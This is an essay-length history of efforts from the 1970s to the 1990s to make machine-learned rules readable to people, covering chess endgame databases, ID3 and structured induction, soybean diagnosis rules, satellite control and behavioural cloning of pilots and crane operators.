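Another answer to the technomorph does not require a machine to resemble a mind. Vlaanderen (1994), in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, rejected the idea that artificial intelligence should imitate human intelligence. A wheel does its job very well without being an artificial leg. But people have to exchange information with programs both when they build a system and when they use it, so she made compatibility with human thinking a condition of good design. On this view, a machine may calculate in any way, as long as there is an accurate account of the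 result in terms its users can work with. Thompson's table remains a hard case because nobody had such an account for it.

### Decisions that people can refute

Michie and Johnston insisted that people be able to understand a program either when a problem is so difficult that a person and a machine must work on it together, or when the decisions involved put lives or the economy at risk. They did not demand this of every program. If a program schedules jobs better than a project manager, for example, the manager may be happy to leave it alone.

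For decisions of the latter kind, they wanted the program's reasoning to be open to refutation as well as inspection, so that a supervisor could find a mistaken reason and overrule the program because of it. Suppose an air traffic system suddenly sends flights from the East Coast to Dallas. This may be a brilliant solution to a problem that the supervisors have not noticed, or it may be a fault, and supervisors who see only the decision cannot tell which. Thompson's program had separated its king and rook for good reason, but the masters thought the move was a blunder. The book suggests that society may one day refuse to certify systems on which many people depend if nobody can follow their strategies, just as it came to test vehicles for noise and fumes as well as roadworthiness.

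The book supports this argument with accidents and near-accidents. The best known is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes, and an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later testified that he had been unable to follow events. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, and Michie and Johnston stress its finding that the operators were confused.

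That finding is accurate, but the commission also blamed poor training and unclear procedures. One important source of confusion was a control room light that showed only that a relief valve had been sent the signal to close, when the valve had in fact stuck open. A better indicator could have shown the operators that it was open. Michie and Johnston thought this kind of repair to a display was inadequate for Thompson's table. The accident is strong evidence for designing control rooms around their operators, but weaker evidence that the reasoning inside a computer must follow human concepts.

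Their example from the steel industry is more relevant to the argument. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated mill at Ijmuiden, and output fell below that of plants with traditional controls. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the programs. They became unsure of themselves, stood back and intervened too late, and sometimes left the controls unattended. The consultants recommended displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions. But the designers had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could no longer see what they were rolling. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much of the fall in output came from the opaque programs and how much from the operators being unable to see the steel.

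The missile warnings fit the argument only in part. Over eight months in 1979 and 1980, the North American Air Defense Command's centre in Colorado sent out three false alerts of a Soviet attack. Michie and Johnston attribute the first to an operator who had loaded a tape meant for an exercise, and the second to the failure of a single integrated circuit. The third arose from an apparent attempt to reproduce the second. More intelligible reasoning would not have prevented a loading error or a broken chip. The cancellation of the alerts, however, supports the case for refutability. Officers could compare the warnings with reports from the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and they called off the alerts within minutes. They needed independent evidence against the computer's conclusion more than an explanation of its reasoning.

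These systems show that people can lose control of machinery they do not understand. None of them had learned its behaviour from data or was a table like Thompson's, so Michie's claim about machine knowledge extends the lesson by analogy. A medical example in the book is closer to his claim. Doctors used a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain only under pressure from their superiors, because it could not explain its diagnoses and they did not feel confident in it. Michie and Johnston contrast it with Mycin, an expert system for infectious diseases that could show how it had reached its advice. Yet hospitals never adopted Mycin for routine use, so the ability to explain was not enough to get a program accepted.

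Michie and Johnston wrote that if designers carried on as before, there was little doubt that the machines of the 1990s would become unusable. This was their most sweeping forecast, and it was wrong. Computers in the 1990s were far more complicated than those of 1984, but many more people used them. Most users managed without understanding what went on inside, as Michie and Johnston's project manager does with the scheduling program. People seem to need to understand a machine when they have to question or replace its decisions, and complexity alone does not create that need.

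### An expert with the whole table

In 1983 Michie and Danny Kopec, a chess master who had studied machine representations of chess knowledge at Edinburgh, wrote a report on the general problem for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. Its subtitle referred to "dangers and remedies". The title places the difficulty in the relation between the machine's representations and the user's concepts, so a mismatch can remain even when the program is correct and the user is competent. Eleven years later, Vlaanderen considered the problem from the other direction, as the difficulty of getting an expert's knowledge into a program that organises knowledge differently. She thought such mismatches were obvious but found that they had received little attention in the artificial intelligence literature.

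Thompson's next results made it possible to test whether an expert could close the gap by study. In 1983 he computed a table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Players had believed since the mid-nineteenth century that the knight's side could usually draw by reaching a particular defensive position. The table showed that, ignoring the fifty-move rule, the bishops generally win, though they can take 66 moves to capture the knight. *A Prophecy Fulfilled*, an article in the endgame magazine *EG*, presented the result as evidence that a computer could change endgame theory.

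Winning with the bishops was a harder test of human understanding than winning with the queen against the rook. Berliner and Day had known a good deal about how to win their endgame, though not enough, but nobody had a method for the bishops because nobody had thought the endgame was generally won. John Roycroft, the editor of *EG* and an authority on endgames, set out to master it using the computed database. He could look up which moves won and how far away the win was, but he had to work out for himself any stages, aims or warning signs that would make sense of a sixty-move sequence. He called his 1988 account of the work *Expert against Oracle*.

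Unlike the demonstration in Toronto, Roycroft's attempt involved studying the machine's answers as well as playing against them. It also raised the possibility, which the idea of a human window tends to obscure, that for some tasks no short set of human concepts reproduces perfect play. A comprehensible method for such a task would have to give up some accuracy or leave some positions unexplained. One expert's work on one endgame could not show how common such tasks are. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, still treated building concepts from raw databases as a research problem in fields where people had no effective concepts of their own.

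Asking experts to write down the missing rules was not a general solution either. In a talk in April 1984, Michie reported that in tests at his Edinburgh laboratory, experts were less able to state their knowledge the more complex the skill was. They could still choose good examples, as they did when training apprentices. He therefore proposed that programs learn the rules from examples, which could come from an expert or from a table like Thompson's. A program might then compress millions of entries into a compact set of rules that people could read. But a compact set could still be unreadable. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie on learned chess rules, wrote in his thesis that earlier programs of this kind had produced rules that suited the machine but were opaque to the user.

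## Learning readable rules for chess endgames and crop disease, 1978 to 1988

Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, wrote ID3, a program that learned decision trees from examples, after Donald Michie gave him a chess problem in the late 1970s. The task was to determine, from patterns on the board alone, whether a king and knight facing a king and rook would lose within a fixed number of moves. ID3 produced trees that solved the problem without a mistake, but people found them very hard to follow. Alen Shapiro, Stephen Muggleton and others spent much of the next ten years trying to make machine-learned rules easier to understand.

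### How ID3 grows a tree

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3 in detail. ID3 starts with a set of cases whose classes are known. It chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the class, sorts the cases into groups by their answers, and repeats this within each group until all the cases in a group belong to the same class.

Quinlan measured uncertainty by entropy. If a fraction p of the cases belongs to one class and the remaining fraction q to the other, then:

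entropy = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Entropy is 0 bits when all the cases belong to one class and 1 bit when they are evenly divided. The information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, with each group weighted by its share of the cases.

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, illustrates ID3 with the decision whether to use an umbrella. The decision depends on three features: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. The umbrella is worth using in only one of the twelve combinations, when it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked. The entropy of the twelve cases is 0.4138 bits.

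| First question | Cases of "use" in each group | Average entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather? | wet 1 of 4, dry 0 of 4, blustery 0 of 4 | 4/12 × 0.8113 = 0.2704 | 0.1434 |
| Sheltered? | no 1 of 6, yes 0 of 6 | 6/12 × 0.6500 = 0.3250 | 0.0888 |
| Soaked? | no 1 of 6, yes 0 of 6 | 6/12 × 0.6500 = 0.3250 | 0.0888 |

ID3 therefore tests the weather first. The dry and blustery groups need no further tests. In the wet group, "sheltered?" and "soaked?" have equal gains, so the program takes the one that comes first in its input file, which is "sheltered?". A reader might conclude from the finished tree that shelter matters more than being soaked, but the order of these two features in the tree reflects only their order in the file.

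For large collections, ID3 grew a tree from a random sample of the cases and looked for cases outside the sample that the tree got wrong. It added some of these exceptions to the sample and grew a new tree, repeating the process until it found no exceptions.

### Chess trees with no mistakes

In one version of the rook-and-knight problem, Quinlan described 1.4 million positions using 49 yes-or-no features. Many positions shared a description, so ID3 had only 715 different descriptions to classify. A tree of about 150 nodes, counting both questions and answers, classified them all correctly, in effect replacing a table of 1.4 million entries.

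Quinlan also tested ID3 on cases it had not seen. When he trained it on a random fifth of the descriptions, its trees classified more than 84% of the rest correctly, whereas always giving the more common answer would have scored about 65%. A version with 39 features and 551 descriptions needed a tree of similar size and gave almost the same accuracy. According to Shapiro, Quinlan's learned classifiers ran five times as efficiently as the best ones written by people.

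Shapiro, who worked closely with learned trees, judged such rules opaque, but he cites no experiment in which players tried to use a tree. The trees are hard to understand because ID3 chooses whichever feature best separates the cases that reach a given point in the tree, while players group positions by ideas, such as a knight cut off from its king. Two neighbouring branches may therefore test unrelated features, and no part of the tree need correspond to an idea that a player would recognise.

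Companies nevertheless used ID3. Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote in 1988 that it was the basis of every commercially viable system for learning rules from examples. Its uses included classifying lymphatic cancers and evaluating test firings of the space shuttle's main engine.

Cendrowska (1987) blamed the method of growing trees. A tree has to start every case with the same question, even when that question is irrelevant to many of them. Suppose an alarm should sound if A and B are both high, or if C and D are both high. Two rules with two conditions each can state this, but the smallest tree needs six questions because it has to repeat the questions about C and D on two branches. Cendrowska's program, PRISM, learned separate rules instead, so that a person could read each one by itself. Gaines (1995) later compared an ID3 tree for the rook-and-knight endgame with equivalent rules and with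 a set of rules with exceptions. Such rules remove repetition, but they do not add any of the ideas a player would use to group the positions.

### One small tree for each idea

Shapiro and Tim Niblett, a colleague in Edinburgh, based their remedy, structured induction, on the way programmers break a large task into smaller procedures. An expert divides the problem into named subproblems and keeps dividing them until a programmer can write a short test for each remaining feature. ID3 then learns a small tree for each subproblem from examples, starting at the bottom, and each finished tree becomes a named feature in the tree above it.

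They tried the method first on king and pawn against king, with Black to move, which has 83,622 legal positions. Niblett acted as the expert and based his five subproblems on a textbook account of the endgame. One was whether the pawn could reach the last rank without its king moving, and another covered pawns at the edge of the board. A complete table of results supplied the correct answers for the examples. The work took about six person-weeks, and the finished trees classified every position correctly.

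There were six trees, one for each subproblem and one to combine them, and the largest had 20 nodes. Each was a checklist in which one answer to a question gives the result and the other leads to the next question. Some questions were needed only for very rare positions. Removing two of them from the tree for "can the pawn run?" cut it from 17 nodes to 13 and caused an error in about one position in 50,000. Shapiro suggested that in harder problems people might do better with a slightly incomplete rule that stayed within the human window, as long as they had another way to handle the exceptions.

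The other endgame Shapiro tried was much harder. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one square from promotion, against a king and rook, and it is White's turn. There are 209,718 legal positions, and the rule had to determine whether White could win in each. None of the chess books he consulted covered this case, and the masters he asked did not believe anyone could write out the rules. He also had no table of results at first, so people had to supply the answers as well as the structure.

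Two students at the University of Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, worked out the first version with Shapiro. None of the three was a strong player. They reasoned that White must win unless something delays the promotion and Black can take advantage of the delay. The black rook might, for example, check the white king, threaten mate, or attack the king and the new queen at the same time. These kinds of delay became the named subproblems. Shapiro allowed no more than seven features in any tree and tried to keep the program for each basic feature short enough to fit on one screen. The final rule had nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all.

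Danny Kopec, the chess master who had written with Michie about mismatches between machines and people, then supplied positions intended to make the rule fail. Shapiro saved four versions of the rule as the work went on and later checked them against a table of results.

| Examples supplied so far | Positions wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1,918 | 99.09% |
| 181 | 227 | 99.89% |
| 261 | 69 | 99.97% |
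| 364 | 15 | 99.993% |

The first version took four person-weeks, and the other three took six more. Shapiro used the table to correct the last fifteen errors in under two hours. Robert Reinke, another Illinois student, later used the method to identify the positions that White loses, which took him less than two weeks.

### An explanation from the rule itself

Shapiro attributed the quick repair to a feature that printed each question and its answer as the program classified a position. Suppose the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. If White promotes the pawn on a8, the rook moves to d8, where it attacks both the white king and the new queen. The queen cannot safely take the rook because the black king guards it.

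The full printout for this position contained nineteen questions, many of them about possibilities that did not apply. A shorter version listed four observations: the black king guards the square the rook needs, the new queen does not attack that king, the king is not in the rook's way, and the white king is on the edge of the board but not on a8. The resulting conclusions were that Black has a double attack, that this delays the promotion, and that White has not won. Kopec preferred the shorter version, but his preference does not show whether it would have helped a weaker player understand other positions.

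A program could classify a chess position correctly but give the wrong reason. The experts had supplied a feature for checkmate, but ID3 left it out of the top tree because other features already gave the right answer in those positions. In one position where White was checkmated, the program reported that White had not won because its king was on the promotion square. The experts did not mind at first, since they rarely think about checkmate in this endgame. But Shapiro realised that anyone relying on the explanations needed the program to classify positions for the right reasons. He proposed letting experts add requirements, such as requiring the rule to include the checkmate feature.

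### What the experts supplied

Shapiro tested what the hierarchy contributed by giving ID3 the 36 basic features from all nine trees and using it to grow a single flat tree. He made 50 such trees with different settings, using the full set of 3,196 distinct descriptions of positions. All 50 were correct. They averaged about 96 nodes, compared with 108 in the structured rule, and took 15.5% less computation to run. Yet he considered them far harder to understand. Accuracy and total size can't explain that difference, since the flat trees were just as accurate and usually smaller.

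The hierarchy also reduced the number of examples ID3 needed. ID3 could rebuild the structured rule from 61 examples but needed about 175 to grow a correct flat tree. The 66 flat trees Shapiro grew using only the 61 examples classified an average of 72% of positions correctly. Answering "won" every time would have scored 62%.

Shapiro also expressed the difference in bits. Before any rule is applied, the entropy of the answer is 0.959 bits per position. The flat trees grown from 61 examples removed an average of 0.151 bits, and the structured rule removed all 0.959. He attributed the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, to the structure that people had supplied. He warned that part of the gap might arise because ID3 performs less well with 36 features at once than with a few.

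The 84% also does not account for a large human contribution. The flat trees used the same 36 features as the structured rule, and people had invented and programmed all of them, with an average of about fifteen lines of code each. Shapiro did not know how he would have found an adequate set of features without first dividing up the problem. The experts supplied the names, hierarchy, features and examples, and ID3 worked out which tests each tree needed and in what order.

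Gaines returned to this endgame in 1995 and found that a learned set of rules with exceptions closely resembled the structure the experts had produced. A better notation can evidently recover some of the organisation that is hard to see in a tree. But people had found useful features for this endgame before Gaines worked on it.

Shapiro rated the comprehensibility of the rules himself and did not test whether other people could apply them. He reported that he had known nothing about the endgame when he started and could later discuss it with Kopec on equal terms. But he had spent weeks building and correcting the rule, so his progress is weak evidence of what someone would learn by reading it. He published the work as a book, *Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, in 1987.

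### Duce: new concepts for a person to name

Muggleton, a former student of Michie's, tried to make the computer find the intermediate concepts. His program Duce, which he described in 1987, started with a long list of rules made from the training examples and searched for ways to shorten it. One way was to find a group of conditions that appeared together in many rules and replace it with a single new condition.

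Suppose twenty rules for identifying animals all include "has hair" and "gives milk". Duce could define a new condition that meant both and use it in each rule. Twenty mentions of the new condition would replace forty of the old ones, but the definition would add one rule containing three terms. Before making the change, Duce showed the proposed concept to a person, who could name it or reject it. Here the person would probably name it "mammal". If the repeated conditions were "has a tail" and "lives in Africa", the change might save just as many terms, but the person could reject it because the combination was not a useful concept. Some of Duce's other changes made rules more general than the examples, and the person then judged whether the new rule was true.

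With Duce, the expert only had to recognise good parts of the hierarchy when they appeared, rather than think of it in advance as in structured induction. People still supplied the starting features. Muggleton went on to develop related methods for logical rules about relations between things, which became inductive logic programming.

Michie and Hayes-Michie called Duce and its successor, Cigol, the first fully successful programs for structuring problems automatically. They also looked for an endgame that experts could not master. Tests had shown that Roycroft had at least partly mastered two bishops against a knight, so they moved on to two bishops against a queen, which they considered less accessible and which has about a hundred million positions.

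The researchers sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. The same difficulty affects Duce, because a person can easily approve a concept like "mammal" but may have no basis for judging a new concept in an endgame that nobody understands.

### The soybean study

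Ryszard Michalski, at the University of Illinois, also worked on readable rules in these years, and his best-known example came from farming. In 1980 he and R. L. Chilausky compared two ways of getting the rules for an expert system to diagnose fifteen soybean diseases. A plant pathologist stated one set of rules, and a program called AQ11 learned the other from diagnosed cases, each described by 35 features such as the time of year, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves and stem.

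AQ11 took one case of a disease and searched for general descriptions that fitted it but not cases of the other diseases. It kept the best description, set aside all the cases it covered, and started again from one that remained. This produced a short list of alternative rules for each disease, so diagnoses did not all have to begin with the same question.

Michalski and Chilausky trained AQ11 on 290 cases and tested the learned rules and the expert's rules on 340 others. For each test case, the system scored every disease by how well the rules for it matched the case. The correct disease ranked first in 97.6% of test cases with the learned rules and 71.8% with the expert's rules.

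The comparison shows that the rules an expert states can be much less accurate than rules learned from cases. The pathologist may still have diagnosed plants as well as the learned rules did, using knowledge he did not manage to put into his own rules. AQ11 also had an advantage because its training cases came from the same collection as the test cases.

Shapiro cited the soybean work as evidence that experts could understand learned rules and check them mentally, at least for a problem of this difficulty. Elsewhere in his thesis, he called the rules' transparency to users reasonable but not ideal. Even short rules can mislead, as two rules for Rhizoctonia root rot show. Both require an abnormal stem with brown cankers below the soil line. One also requires normal leaves, and the other requires leaves that are not malformed. The rules look like separate alternatives, but normal leaves are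 never malformed, so the second rule covers every case that the first does. A reader who knows about plants can work this out, but the rules do not indicate it.

### Michalski's comprehensibility postulate

In his 1983 essay *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" that combined several requirements for what a learning program should produce.

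The results of machine learning should be "symbolic descriptions of given entities". This requirement excludes a list of trained weights with no stated meaning, but Quinlan's decision trees meet it even though they are opaque.

The descriptions should also be "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce", so both the concepts and their arrangement should be familiar. Shapiro's flat trees had the same basic features as his structured rule, so they differed from it mainly in arrangement. The requirement is harder to apply to a problem like the pawn-and-rook endgame, where no expert had written a description to compare with the result. The soybean study also shows that the requirement could conflict with accuracy if a program copied an expert's stated rules too closely.

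Each component should be "comprehensible as single 'chunks' of information". A chess player can treat a named subproblem such as "double attack" as one chunk, without having to think through the tree beneath it every time.

Michalski also wanted the components to be "directly interpretable in natural language". Shapiro's printouts met this condition because someone had written a sentence for every feature. But a program could print English sentences for a flat tree just as easily, and the reader would still have to make sense of the order of the sentences.

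The last requirement was that descriptions should "relate quantitative and qualitative concepts in an integrated fashion". For example, a soybean rule might combine rainfall, a measurement, with canker colour, a category. A person should be able to read both in one statement rather than having to combine the outputs of two models.

The postulate described the results Michalski wanted but gave no way to measure whether a particular reader understood them. He added rough limits on the form of rules, such as few conditions, little nesting of brackets, and no self-reference. Michie went further and designed a computer language, CDL-1, to accept only rules that people should be able to follow. He based it on Shapiro's finding that people could work through decision trees that were linear and had no more than about seven tests.

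The simpler of Shapiro's endgames shows why such limits were not enough. In 1977 D. Beal had written a table of 48 rules that classified king and pawn against king positions quickly and correctly, but Shapiro called it "completely opaque to human inspection". He replaced it with linear trees, four of which had no more than six questions each. But he and Niblett had often changed a feature's definition to correct a single wrong answer, and he admitted that some features had become "cumbersome" and "internally opaque". Those four trees were within the limits he recommended, but a player might follow every step without understanding the conditions being tested.

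## Turning learned control into readable rules, 1987 to 1995

In 1987 Claude Sammut, an Australian computer scientist, worked with Michie's pole-balancing program, BOXES, and found that its tables of settings could be reduced to a rule of a few lines. He was at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, working on a procedure for controlling a satellite in orbit that the Westinghouse Corporation had commissioned, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, a page from the University of New South Wales. He used the pole and cart as a test bed.

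### One rule from many runs

A BOXES table that had learned to balance the pole was usually good in only part of its range. The program had steered the cart and pole into a small set of situations and gained most of its experience there. Started somewhere else, it could drop the pole almost at once. Sammut therefore pooled the settings from many learning runs to make one general table. Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, report that they could then simplify the table until a readable rule emerged:

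1. If the pole is rotating left faster than a set limit, push left. If it is rotating right faster than a set limit, push right.
2. Otherwise, if the pole leans too far left, push left. If it leans too far right, push right.
3. Otherwise, if the cart is moving left too fast, push right. If it is moving right too fast, push left.
4. Otherwise, if the cart is too far left, push right. If it is too far right, push left.

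The controller goes down the list and acts on the first condition that holds. It checks the pole before the cart because a falling pole ends a run sooner than a drifting cart. A reader would have to compare many entries in a BOXES table to discover this order.

In 1987 Makarovic had derived a rule with the same logical structure from the equations of motion. BOXES learned only from the results of its own pushes, so the agreement is good evidence that the pooled table reflected the physics of the task rather than chance results from a few runs.

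A reader can also find fault with the rule. Pushing the cart right tips the pole left, and steps 1 and 2 then send the cart left to catch it, which is the opposite of what steps 3 and 4 seem to intend. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) gives a standard control formula in which a cart to the right of centre gets an extra push to the right, so that the pole tips towards the middle and the cart follows it. The directions in steps 3 and 4 may be a misprint, but the reversal would have been much harder to notice from the table alone.

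### A satellite with hidden equations

Sammut and Michie then applied the same form of rule to the satellite by hand. Their client supplied a simulation as compiled code, which they could run but not read. Thrusters could apply a torque about each of the satellite's three axes (yaw, roll and pitch). The satellite started 10 degrees out of position on every axis and turning at 0.025 degrees a second. The controller had to bring each angle within 3 degrees of zero and each rate within 0.005 degrees a second, hold them there, and use as little propellant as possible. The drag of the thin atmosphere and the satellite's inertia changed slowly, and the controller had no measurement of either.

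They still checked each rate before the corresponding angle. To decide which axis should come first, they let the satellite drift and saw that pitch changed fastest, followed by roll. Their first rule, which worked but was slow, therefore checked pitch, roll and yaw in that order and fired one thruster at full power against the first error it found.

The problem was easy to see in the rule. A strict order makes sense for a pole and cart, where one push affects everything, but the satellite had separate thrusters for each axis. Sammut and Michie split the rule into three so that all the axes could be corrected at once, which more than halved the time. The satellite still used a lot of propellant because every correction was at full power. They therefore replaced each of the three rules with a small table that allowed half thrust, quarter thrust or none.

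| Version | Seconds to bring the satellite under control | Propellant used |
|---|---|---|
| One ordered rule, one thruster at a time | 8,700 | 11.2 units |
| Three separate rules, full thrust | 4,090 | 7.68 units |
| Three tables, graded thrust | 5,290 | 1.66 units |

The graded version took 29% longer than the one before it and used 78% less propellant. Its table for yaw had fifteen entries:

| | Turning fast, negative | Turning negative | Rate acceptable | Turning positive | Turning fast, positive |
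|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yaw too positive** | ¼ | 0 | −¼ | −½ | −full |
| **Yaw acceptable** | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| **Yaw too negative** | full | ½ | ¼ | 0 | −¼ |

A person can run this controller in their head. At the start, the yaw is too positive and rising fast, so the thruster fires at full power in the negative direction. Once the satellite is turning back at a moderate rate, the thrust in the table is zero and the satellite coasts. If it turns back too quickly, a quarter thrust slows it down. The table's entries are also symmetrical, so a wrong sign would be easy to spot.

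So the final controller was a look-up table, as BOXES had been, but a much smaller one. It used three tables of fifteen entries each, 45 in total, while a single table for every combination of the three axes would have needed 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375.

Sammut and Michie did all this in less than two days. They wrote that the analogy with the pole had started them in the right direction but had also led them to assume, wrongly, that the checks must follow a strict order. They could drop that assumption and keep the rest because they could see which part was wrong. This is a rare concrete case of people reusing and correcting something that came from a learned model, and it is hard to imagine them doing the same with a pooled BOXES table.

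The study shows much less about machine learning on spacecraft, since no program learned anything on the satellite. The form of the rule came from BOXES, and two people did the rest. These two knew the name and permitted range of every quantity and which thruster acted on which axis, so the satellite was not completely a black box to them. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) calls choosing the boundaries of the boxes trivial, because the designers had already specified them.

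The comparison with conventional engineering is even weaker. The client told Sammut and Michie that their rules had "marginally outperformed" its own controller, which engineers had designed with full knowledge of the equations. The client gave them no figures, so nobody else can check the margin or tell what the client measured.

### Learning from pilots

For many skills, people could not have written such tables. Sammut gives the example of container crane operators, some of whom are much better than their colleagues and than automatic controllers but cannot explain how they do it. Michie proposed recording what skilled people did and letting a program learn the rules from the recordings. He later named this "behavioural cloning". Suc and Bratko (1999) think Donaldson was probably the first to do it, in 1964. Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie applied it to pole balancing in 1990.

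In the best-known experiment, reported in *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), three people each flew a simulated aircraft thirty times. The flight plan had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left back towards the runway, line up, descend and land. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the new setting and the state of the aircraft, producing about 90,000 records in total.

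A pilot reacts to something that happened a moment earlier, so the researchers paired each action with the aircraft's state a short time before it. They could only estimate the delay, because pilots often anticipate what will happen. They also discarded most of the small stick movements that occur whenever a pilot lets the stick return to the centre.

Quinlan's program C4.5, a successor to ID3, then learned a separate decision tree for each of four controls (elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps) in each stage, or 28 trees for every pilot. The researchers kept each pilot's records separate because one person may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle and another by moving the nose up and down, and averaging the two styles might not produce an autopilot that could fly at all. To simplify the trees, they cut back more and more branches until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft,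 then used the smallest trees that still worked.

The resulting autopilots could fly the whole plan, including the landing. Some of their rules were very simple. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off amounted to "once the aircraft is moving, pull back hard until the nose is 4 degrees up, then level the stick".

Even this rule can mislead a reader who understands every word of it. Bain and Sammut (2001) explain in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, because the autopilot reproduced the pilot's delay and the aircraft kept rotating in the meantime. A reader who did not know about the delay would predict the wrong angle.

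Other trees were far too long to read. Bain and Sammut measured them in lines of code, which they say overstates their size by a factor of less than two. The take-off trees came to 221 lines and the landing trees to 8,542. C4.5 had learned the landing trees from 8,428 recorded examples, about one line per example, so they were closer to Thompson's chess table than to advice a flying instructor might give.

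Besides their length, the way the trees worked together made them hard to understand. In the left turn, the roller tree banks the aircraft and the elevator tree pulls the nose up as the bank increases. Together they produce a coordinated turn, but neither tree refers to the other, and no line in either describes a turn. They are linked through the aircraft's bank angle, which the rollers change and the elevator tree responds to. The researchers had to prune the two trees much further than usual to make them presentable, so readers saw a simplified version of the rules for the turn.

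The trees also contained no goals, such as "get down to the runway's heading and then level the wings". They connected the present state of the aircraft directly to an action, so a reader could find out what the autopilot would do but had to guess why. The lack of goals also made the autopilots brittle. In a situation unlike any in the pilot's flights, a tree could fail completely because it had no goal to guide the choice of a sensible action.

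### Steadier than the teacher

Within the range of their training, the autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they had learned from. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had seen the same thing in pole balancing and called it the "clean-up effect".

The usual explanation is that a pilot repeats good habits, while lapses are scattered. Suppose that in one kind of situation a pilot eases the stick back eighteen times and pushes it forward twice through inattention. An unpruned tree might include branches for the two lapses. Pruning removes branches that rest on so few examples, so the finished tree always moves the stick back in that situation.

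Pruning can only remove inconsistent mistakes. If a pilot always turned too late, the tree would learn to do the same. Pruning also cannot distinguish a rare lapse from a rare but correct response to a gust of wind, so the pruning that made the autopilots smooth may have contributed to their brittleness.

Some of the smoothness in the flying experiment came from the researchers' programming rather than from learning. They had programmed the autopilot to set each control to an average of its recent values, so the stick could not jump from one position to another. However, this experiment is not the only evidence that clones can surpass their originals. Bratko reviewed work on aircraft, cranes, pole balancing and industrial machining, and reports that clones had "occasionally" done so in all of these domains.

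### Finding the operator's strategy

Ivan Bratko and Tanja Urbančič, in Slovenia, wanted clones that both reproduced a skill and explained it. If a program could explain how an exceptional crane operator worked, less gifted operators might learn from it. In 1994 they asked operators of a simulated crane to describe their method, either to teach a novice or to help someone write a program. None of the descriptions worked when followed literally, but their wording revealed how the operators thought about the task. One operator described the speed as falling towards zero in swings, and changed the force shortly before the speed reached its next low or high point. The learning programs, by contrast, received only exact numbers for each instant.

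Bratko describes an experiment that shows how far people's skill could exceed their ability to describe it. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what it was. They saw four moving bars, labelled A to D, and had 150 attempts, at an eighth of normal speed, to bring the cart to the centre of the track with the pole up. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method as a computer program. A one-line formula can do the task, but they spent about a week on many versions of some thirty lines each, and the best one brought the cart to the centre and then let the pole fall.

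The students thought some of their decisions were reflexes they were not aware of. They had also paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in one direction, but their program had access only to the bar's current position.

One of them, Andrej Zalar, later used a learning program on two recordings of his own control. It produced several successful controllers, one of which used only two tests of the cart's position to choose among three weighted sums. That controller was readable by most standards, but it did not describe what Zalar did. He usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the controller changed direction about five times as often. Its behaviour looked more like the textbook formula's than like his.

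A compact clone can therefore describe a working controller accurately without being a good description of how the person it was learned from balances the pole. We cannot detect this mismatch by measuring performance on the task, because the clone's way of pushing and the person's both keep the pole up.

Bratko tried again with information closer to what the operators had talked about. He reduced each measurement to positive, zero or negative, added the direction of the previous push, and dropped every moment at which none of these had changed, which left about 100 of the 999 time points. From these, a decision-tree program recovered a strategy that can be stated in two sentences. While the pole is rotating left, the controller keeps pushing left. When the pole starts to come back up, the controller continues pushing left until the pole is nearly or just upright, and then does the same on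 the other side.

The pole therefore swings from side to side. The tree does not include the cart's position or speed, which is puzzling at first because the task was to move the cart. Experiments with the simulator suggested that if the operator switches a little earlier on one side than on the other, the uneven swings move the cart along. The tree did not specify exactly when to switch, and Bratko found that the timing depended usefully on how far the pole had leaned on its last swing.

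This is a more plausible description of what Zalar was doing, but it rests on two recordings in which he had tried to demonstrate the skill as cleanly as possible. Bratko also grew several trees and picked the one that seemed to capture the strategy most neatly. A stronger test would be to teach the two sentences to new students and see whether they needed fewer attempts.

### Putting the goals back

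Measurements of a machine don't include its operator's aim at a given moment, as Bratko points out, so a program that learns only from measurements and actions will miss it. One way to supply it was to ask experts, as Stirling did in 1995. He had them estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each quantity they cared about. His program, CHURPS, used the estimates to plan a response to every combination of small and large errors, including cases where a control had failed. C4.5 then compressed the plans into decision trees.

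Bain and Sammut report that these controllers were smoother and more robust than clones but needed far more from the expert. For the flying task, the expert had to restate "turn left until the heading is between 140 and 180 degrees" as a list of target values for bank, pitch, airspeed and climb. Shapiro's structured induction involved a similar trade-off, since people supplied the organisation that made the learned parts readable.

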